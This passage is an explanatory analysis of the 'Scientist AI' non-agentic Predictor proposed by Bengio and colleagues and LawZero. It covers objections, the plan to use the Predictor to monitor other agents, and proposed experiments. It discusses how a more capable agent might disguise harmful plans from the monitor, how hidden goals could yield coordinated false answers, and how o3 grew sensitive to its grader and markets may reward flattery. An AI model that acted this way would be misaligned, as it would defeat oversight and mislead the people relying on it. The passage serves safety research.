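One objection is that a predictor trained to ignore its influence will make worse predictions, since people consult it in order to act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that only the training signal ignores this influence, and the Predictor can still take it into account. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the Predictor has to predict what would happen after answers that nobody gives, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

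Critics also doubt that a system without goals can compete with agents that run experiments and choose what to look up, an objection close to Gwern Branwen's case for agents. Bengio and colleagues would put searching and tool use in the program around the Predictor, and count a tool call as successful only if it improves the prediction. That keeps the Predictor out of the feedback loop, but the combined system may be an agent, which the theorem doesn't cover. The approach is also expensive because it calls for training the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

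LawZero mainly proposes using the Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. Competition is less important for this use because the Predictor doesn't have to do the agents' work. But it must still understand what they are doing, and a much more capable agent might disguise a harmful plan.

The hardest objection to answer is that goals might arise without being rewarded. A network may need to learn how planning works to predict people who plan, and it might then use that ability for a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal becomes dangerous only if it produces a coordinated pattern of false answers. Such patterns should be rare, and nothing in training favors them. They also expect many false answers to conflict with the Predictor's stated reasoning, which would raise its training error. But they accept that a network may hold information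 it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

The experiments with o3 suggest that rewarding a model for its score can make it more sensitive to the grader, but not that a model trained without such rewards would have no goals. Selection can also return after training. If customers switch from a predictor whose forecasts they dislike to a more flattering one, the market selects for flattery even though neither company trained for it.

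### What researchers have tested

Experiments support the claims that people prefer flattering answers and that o3 became more sensitive to its grader, but the case for the Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor is consequence-invariant and that their limit follows from its assumptions, but they report no experiments. They specify what the labeling software must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also haven't fully worked out how the plain rule against rewarding consequences relates to the formal definition.

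They propose testing whether the Predictor keeps facts apart from things people say, by asking about the same claim in both forms. They also propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training errors. This search could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none, because it might have missed them.

A cheaper first experiment would start from an existing language model and continue its training with labeled data and LawZero's objective. Researchers could compare the resulting Predictor with a copy trained on users' approval, using the method from the o3 study to change what each model had learned about its readers' wishes. If the training works as intended, new information about what readers want to hear should change the approval model's answers much more than the Predictor's.
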